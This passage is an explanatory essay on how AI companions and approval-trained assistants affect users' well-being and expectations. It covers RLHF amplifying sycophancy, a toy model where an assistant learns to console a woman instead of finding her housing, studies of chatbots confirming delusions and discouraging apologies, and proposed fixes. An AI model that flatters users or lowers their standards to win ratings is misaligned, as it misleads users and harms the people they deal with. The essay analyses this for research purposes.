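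These results conflict less than they seem to. Kirk's and Luettgau's teams mainly compared one kind of AI conversation with another, so their comparisons would have missed any benefit that both kinds shared. It is much easier to show a benefit against a waiting list. Flourish and Kai also give users exercises and encourage them to connect with other people, whereas Kirk and colleagues' chatbot was more like a general-purpose assistant. That could be why the apps worked better, but none of these trials tested it.

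### From weeks to years

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the engagement advantage of warm models over cold ones shrank by about 0.36 of a point per session. At that rate, it would disappear in the seventh week and people would then find the cold models more engaging, but it could just as well have levelled off at 4 points.

Results also differ between models. People felt less understood by Kirk and colleagues' chatbot over the weeks, but slightly better understood by Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic one, which ran on GPT-4o. Both trials used models from 2024, and a commercial companion with a voice and years of shared history might have different effects. The trials also paid people to keep taking part. Outside a trial, people who get bored can leave, so long-term users are probably those who still like the chatbot or want to use it.

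Observational studies have followed ordinary users for a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a survey of about 2,000 adults in four countries that linked increased chatbot use to later loneliness. These findings are worrying, but a failing marriage, for example, could both lead someone to use a chatbot and make them lonelier. The Character.AI study also lost 63 per cent of its original users before the second survey, and statistical correction can only partly make up for that.

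Researchers can also study longer use by asking established users to stop. When Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks, loneliness fell more among those who had held their accounts longer. The drop did not depend on how much time they usually spent with AI each day. Effects may therefore build up over a longer period than a trial of new use covers, although people who signed up early may also differ from those who joined later.

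Years of use matter especially for reference standards. The adults in Ibrahim and colleagues' study had been talking to other people for decades before they spent three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot. A child who confides in such a chatbot every day from the age of ten may form her idea of a good listener from it. If she is dissatisfied with her friends at 20, researchers will have no earlier rating to compare with hers, just as they have none for people who have been poor since birth.

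## When AI systems learn from the approval they shape

A spinal injury stays the same whatever the injured person says about it, as it did when the woman's rating of her life rose from 4 to 6. Poverty is also mostly unaffected by what poor people say about it. Some people profit when the poor are content, and propaganda partly explained the satisfaction of Sen's overworked man, but propagandists seldom get a rating from each listener after each sentence. The developers of an AI assistant can collect such ratings and use them to change how the assistant answers.

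### From ratings to behaviour

People rate an assistant's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by choosing the better of two. Developers use these ratings to train a *preference model*, a separate program that predicts which answers people will prefer. The developers then train the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly. The assistant's answers affect what users believe and expect, and some of those users supply the next round of ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note that developers now also use training material generated from written principles, but that human feedback remains central.

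A small bias among raters can become a large one in the assistant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training.) In a standard model, the chance that people prefer answer y to answer y′ depends on the gap between the two answers' rewards, r:

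P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the developers push towards high rewards.

Suppose that before this training an assistant agrees with a user's false belief 30 per cent of the time and corrects it otherwise. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60 per cent of comparisons, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. After training, the assistant agrees 39 per cent of the time with β at 1 and 76 per cent with β at 5, although the raters are equally biased in both cases. An assistant that initially agreed only once in 1,000 times would still agree fewer than eight times in 1,000 after training with β at 5. If raters had instead preferred the correction by the same margin, training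 with β at 5 would have cut the first assistant's agreement from 30 per cent to about 5 per cent.

In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement. They also cite OpenAI, which blamed a lapse in one of its models on training that gave too much weight to short-term approval.

### A toy model of satisfaction

The next example is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let a person's satisfaction be the outcome they get minus their reference standard:

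satisfaction = outcome − standard

The woman with the spinal injury asks an assistant for help with her housing. Her housing is a 4 and her standard is a 7, so her satisfaction is −3. The assistant can spend six units of effort. Improving her housing by one point takes three units, because the assistant has to find accessible flats, fill in forms and follow up with the council. Lowering her standard by one point takes one unit, because the assistant only has to say a few kind words about how lonely flats can be.

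| Use of the six units | Outcome | Standard | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them spent | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| All spent on better housing | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| All spent on lowering her standard | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Training that rewards satisfaction favours answers that lower her standard, which leaves her content in the housing she started with. Nobody has to plan this, because training will make consoling answers more common if people rate them higher than application forms.

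Measuring her housing separately helps only if the measurement has enough weight in the reward. Suppose a housing officer scores her home, and the reward becomes her satisfaction plus w times that score. A unit of effort spent on housing now earns (1 + w)/3, while a unit spent lowering her standard still earns 1, so improving her housing pays better only when w is greater than 2. With w at 1, consolation earns 3 + 4 = 7 and better housing earns −1 + 6 = 5, so the developers would still be training the assistant to console her, even though they were collecting data on outcomes. With w at 3, consolation earns 15 and better housing earns 17.

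They could instead record her standard of 7 at the start and keep scoring her housing against it, so the system would get no reward for talking her out of wanting a flat.

Sometimes the best way to help someone is to help them lower their standards. If a woman cannot afford any accessible flat, filling in more forms will not get her one, and patients who knew their bowel operation was permanent became more satisfied than those who could still hope for a reversal. A hedonist might also prefer her to be cheerful in poor housing rather than dissatisfied in better housing. But rewarding an AI system for her satisfaction favours consoling her whether a flat is unaffordable or just takes three times the work to find.

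### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

People's standards for AI seem to have risen. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Voters can pick the better answer, call it a tie or say both are bad. The researchers kept only votes on models that had not changed since their release.

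Among 14 pairs of models that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. As far as the researchers could track voters by network address, the same people became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Meanwhile, the models had improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4 per cent at the start and 20.6 per cent at the end. In terms of the toy model, outcomes and standards rose together and satisfaction barely changed.

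The log contains no prompts, so the researchers' controls may have missed a shift toward harder questions. If standards did rise, competition is a likely reason. A company cannot easily persuade users to expect little from its assistant when they can quickly try a rival's. Competition protects standards about housing or marriage less, because people cannot readily compare the alternatives side by side.

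Chen and colleagues also tested a method close to the toy model's fixed standard. They estimated each month's change in harshness from votes on other models and subtracted it from the votes on the model being judged. This cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. Judgments about which of two answers was better showed no drift in 2024, so comparisons seem safer than verdicts on a single answer.

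Comparisons do not protect against flattery, though, since most people in the three-way test by Ibrahim and colleagues chose the sycophantic chatbot. Developers also cannot treat agreement among raters as proof that their ratings are sound. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can bias raters in the same direction, and concludes that the usual checks on agreement would not remove such a bias. The same would presumably hold for users whose expectations came from the same assistant.

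### Approval of conversations that could mislead

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs, if the user hands moral judgments over to the AI, or if the AI takes over actions that should express the user's own values, such as writing a message to end a relationship.

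About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when the AI confirms a delusion about a government plot. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. When the researchers also counted moderate cases and included all three kinds of potential, the share was about 8 per cent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1 per cent for software development.

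To find out what users thought of such conversations, they classified another 500,000 or so that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Approval was also above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users had acted, or judged someone, in a way that did not fit their own values, and many of these users said they regretted it.

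The pattern partly reflects how these cases were found, because the remarks that identify them also reveal what users think of the assistant. A user who writes "you've opened my eyes" is expressing both a new belief and a good opinion of the assistant, while one who writes that they should have trusted their own intuition is already complaining. The ratings therefore don't show how users felt if they were misled or had regrets but didn't say so. They do confirm that people can be misled and pleased at once, and a thumbs-up from such a user trains the preference model to favor the response that misled them.

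Disempowerment potential is also not the same as harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows, but may use that power well. They detected signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of the December conversations, and signs that users had taken actions they regretted or disowned in 0.018 per cent. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message rarely go back to tell the chatbot.

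People may also really want to defer to an assistant. Someone who finds it agonising to write to her landlord may be glad to let an assistant do it, and have nothing to regret. Users chose whether to leave a rating, and each rating covered a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more challenging answer. A man who asks whether his colleagues are plotting against him might give a thumbs-up to anyone who took the question seriously.

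Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Training on approval would produce such a rise, but so would other changes. Users may have grown more willing to confide in the assistant. As models made fewer plain mistakes, users would also have had fewer to complain about, so personal conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

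### A test of the preference model

Users' approval affects an assistant only if the preference model learns it, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model. They generated 360 conversations designed to draw out disempowering replies, such as ones where the user asks the AI to make a moral judgment for them. For each conversation, they sampled 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had another Claude model mark the disempowering ones. Then they had a preference model pick the best reply from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering replies among the winners should have risen with batch size if the preference model favoured them and fallen if it penalised them.

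The share of disempowering replies did not change much. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it did not show the strong preference for disempowering replies that the thumbs-up data might suggest, but it did not filter them out either. The marking was noisy, with near-identical replies sometimes getting different marks, which would hide a real preference. The result is reassuring, but it covers only one preference model from one company, tested on invented conversations. An assistant trained on raw thumbs-up data could turn out worse.

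### Better ratings and fewer apologies

The Claude data cannot show how agreeable answers affect people, because people who are already sure of themselves may seek out agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, assigned the answers at random. In two of their experiments, 1,605 Americans imagined being in a dispute where readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a disapproving chatbot.

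People rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were about 13 per cent more inclined to return for similar advice. They were also 28 and 21 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship in the imagined disputes, and 10 per cent less willing in their own. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read the disapproving answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read the sycophantic one.

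A developer who trained an assistant on these quality ratings would teach it to make users less likely to apologize. The person owed the apology never rates the conversation. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants thought the sycophantic and the disapproving AI were equally objective, so the user is unlikely to mark the flattery down either. One model was asked about a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. It replied that his actions were "unconventional" but seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

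Cheng and colleagues left a neutral chatbot out of the experiments because they found that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people more contrite. In the real conflicts, the researchers heard only one side, and some participants presumably had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are better evidence of bad advice, since outsiders had agreed on who was at fault, but nobody's relationship was at stake.

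The effects of a single conversation could fade or build up. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2025) in which repeated exchanges with AI changed people's perceptual, emotional and social judgments and could amplify their biases. There is thus some evidence that ratings shape an assistant's behaviour and that this behaviour shapes users' judgments. None of these studies tested whether users whose judgments an assistant had changed went on to give ratings that changed the next assistant.

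### Proposals for a different target

The most modest remedy is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making an assistant more sycophantic. In the example above, subtracting 0.41 from the reward for answers that agree would keep agreement with the false belief at 30 per cent. The correction requires someone to know that the belief is false, so it helps little when the woman asks whether she should leave her parents' house.

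Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every provider offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Developers would reward outcomes that appear days or weeks later, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them, and they could always overrule it. Anderson and colleagues admit that delayed outcomes are hard to learn from. If the woman moves into a flat in June, it is hard to tell which of the 200 replies she has received since January helped.

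Regret is also a self-report, which an assistant can affect. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them expressed no regret, even when they had lost money or relationships as a result. These cases would count as successes for a system trained to minimise regret.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose training AI on people's aspirations instead of their reactions in the moment. People say they want accurate and honest assistants, but they reward the ones that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan would judge a business plan by whether the business survives, and advice about a quarrel by whether the relationship recovers. They warn that a system graded only on outcomes would learn to tell useful lies. For example, a patient who hears an inflated account of a treatment's chances may take the pills more regularly. They therefore rule out dishonesty even when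 it would lead to a good outcome.

They concede that someone has to choose which outcome to score. Advice about education, for example, could be scored on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. They would let the user's own goal decide, but an assistant may have changed that goal. If it has spent months telling the woman that flats are lonely, her stated goal may now be to stay with her parents, and the assistant will score well for helping her do so.

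Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from this problem in *Constructive Alignment*. They treat a person's preferences as among the things an AI system changes, and would limit how it may change them. One of their conditions is that people should still endorse what happened when they look back on it with the preferences they end up with. This condition alone would allow talking the woman out of a flat, if it worked. They therefore also want limits on manipulation and protection for accurate beliefs, so that people can still revise their aims for their own reasons.

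Kanwal and Tran describe a stricter rule from Carroll and colleagues, which allows an AI to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Suppose the woman wants a flat now but would come to prefer her parents' house. Finding her a flat could be worse than doing nothing by her later preferences, and talking her out of one is worse by her present preferences, so the assistant would do neither. They think an AI following this rule would do nothing in many real cases.

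In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) proposes measuring value by what people are durably able to do and be, an idea close to Sen's, rather than by their preferences. This is partly because AI systems can become very good at satisfying wants that they helped to create. By this measure, a city with accessible flats would be better for the woman even if she stayed with her parents, because she could change her mind. Ruan lists questions to settle before anyone can calculate such a score, including whose lives count, which losses no gain elsewhere can make up for, and who has the authority to decide.

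Each of these proposals needs someone to decide what counts as good. An AI company that scored the lives of millions of users against its own list of goods would face the charge of élitism that philosophers bring against objective list theories. But training on approval also requires deciding what counts as good. As Anderson and colleagues point out, it measures success at the end of each exchange and counts only the satisfaction of the person typing. It leaves out the satisfaction of the neighbour, sister or ex-husband under discussion, and that of the user a year later.

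Approval does have the advantage of coming from users themselves. A company that replaced it with a measure of well-being should tell users clearly what it was measuring and let them refuse. An optional mode would let them refuse, but the people who would gain most from being challenged may be the least likely to switch it on.
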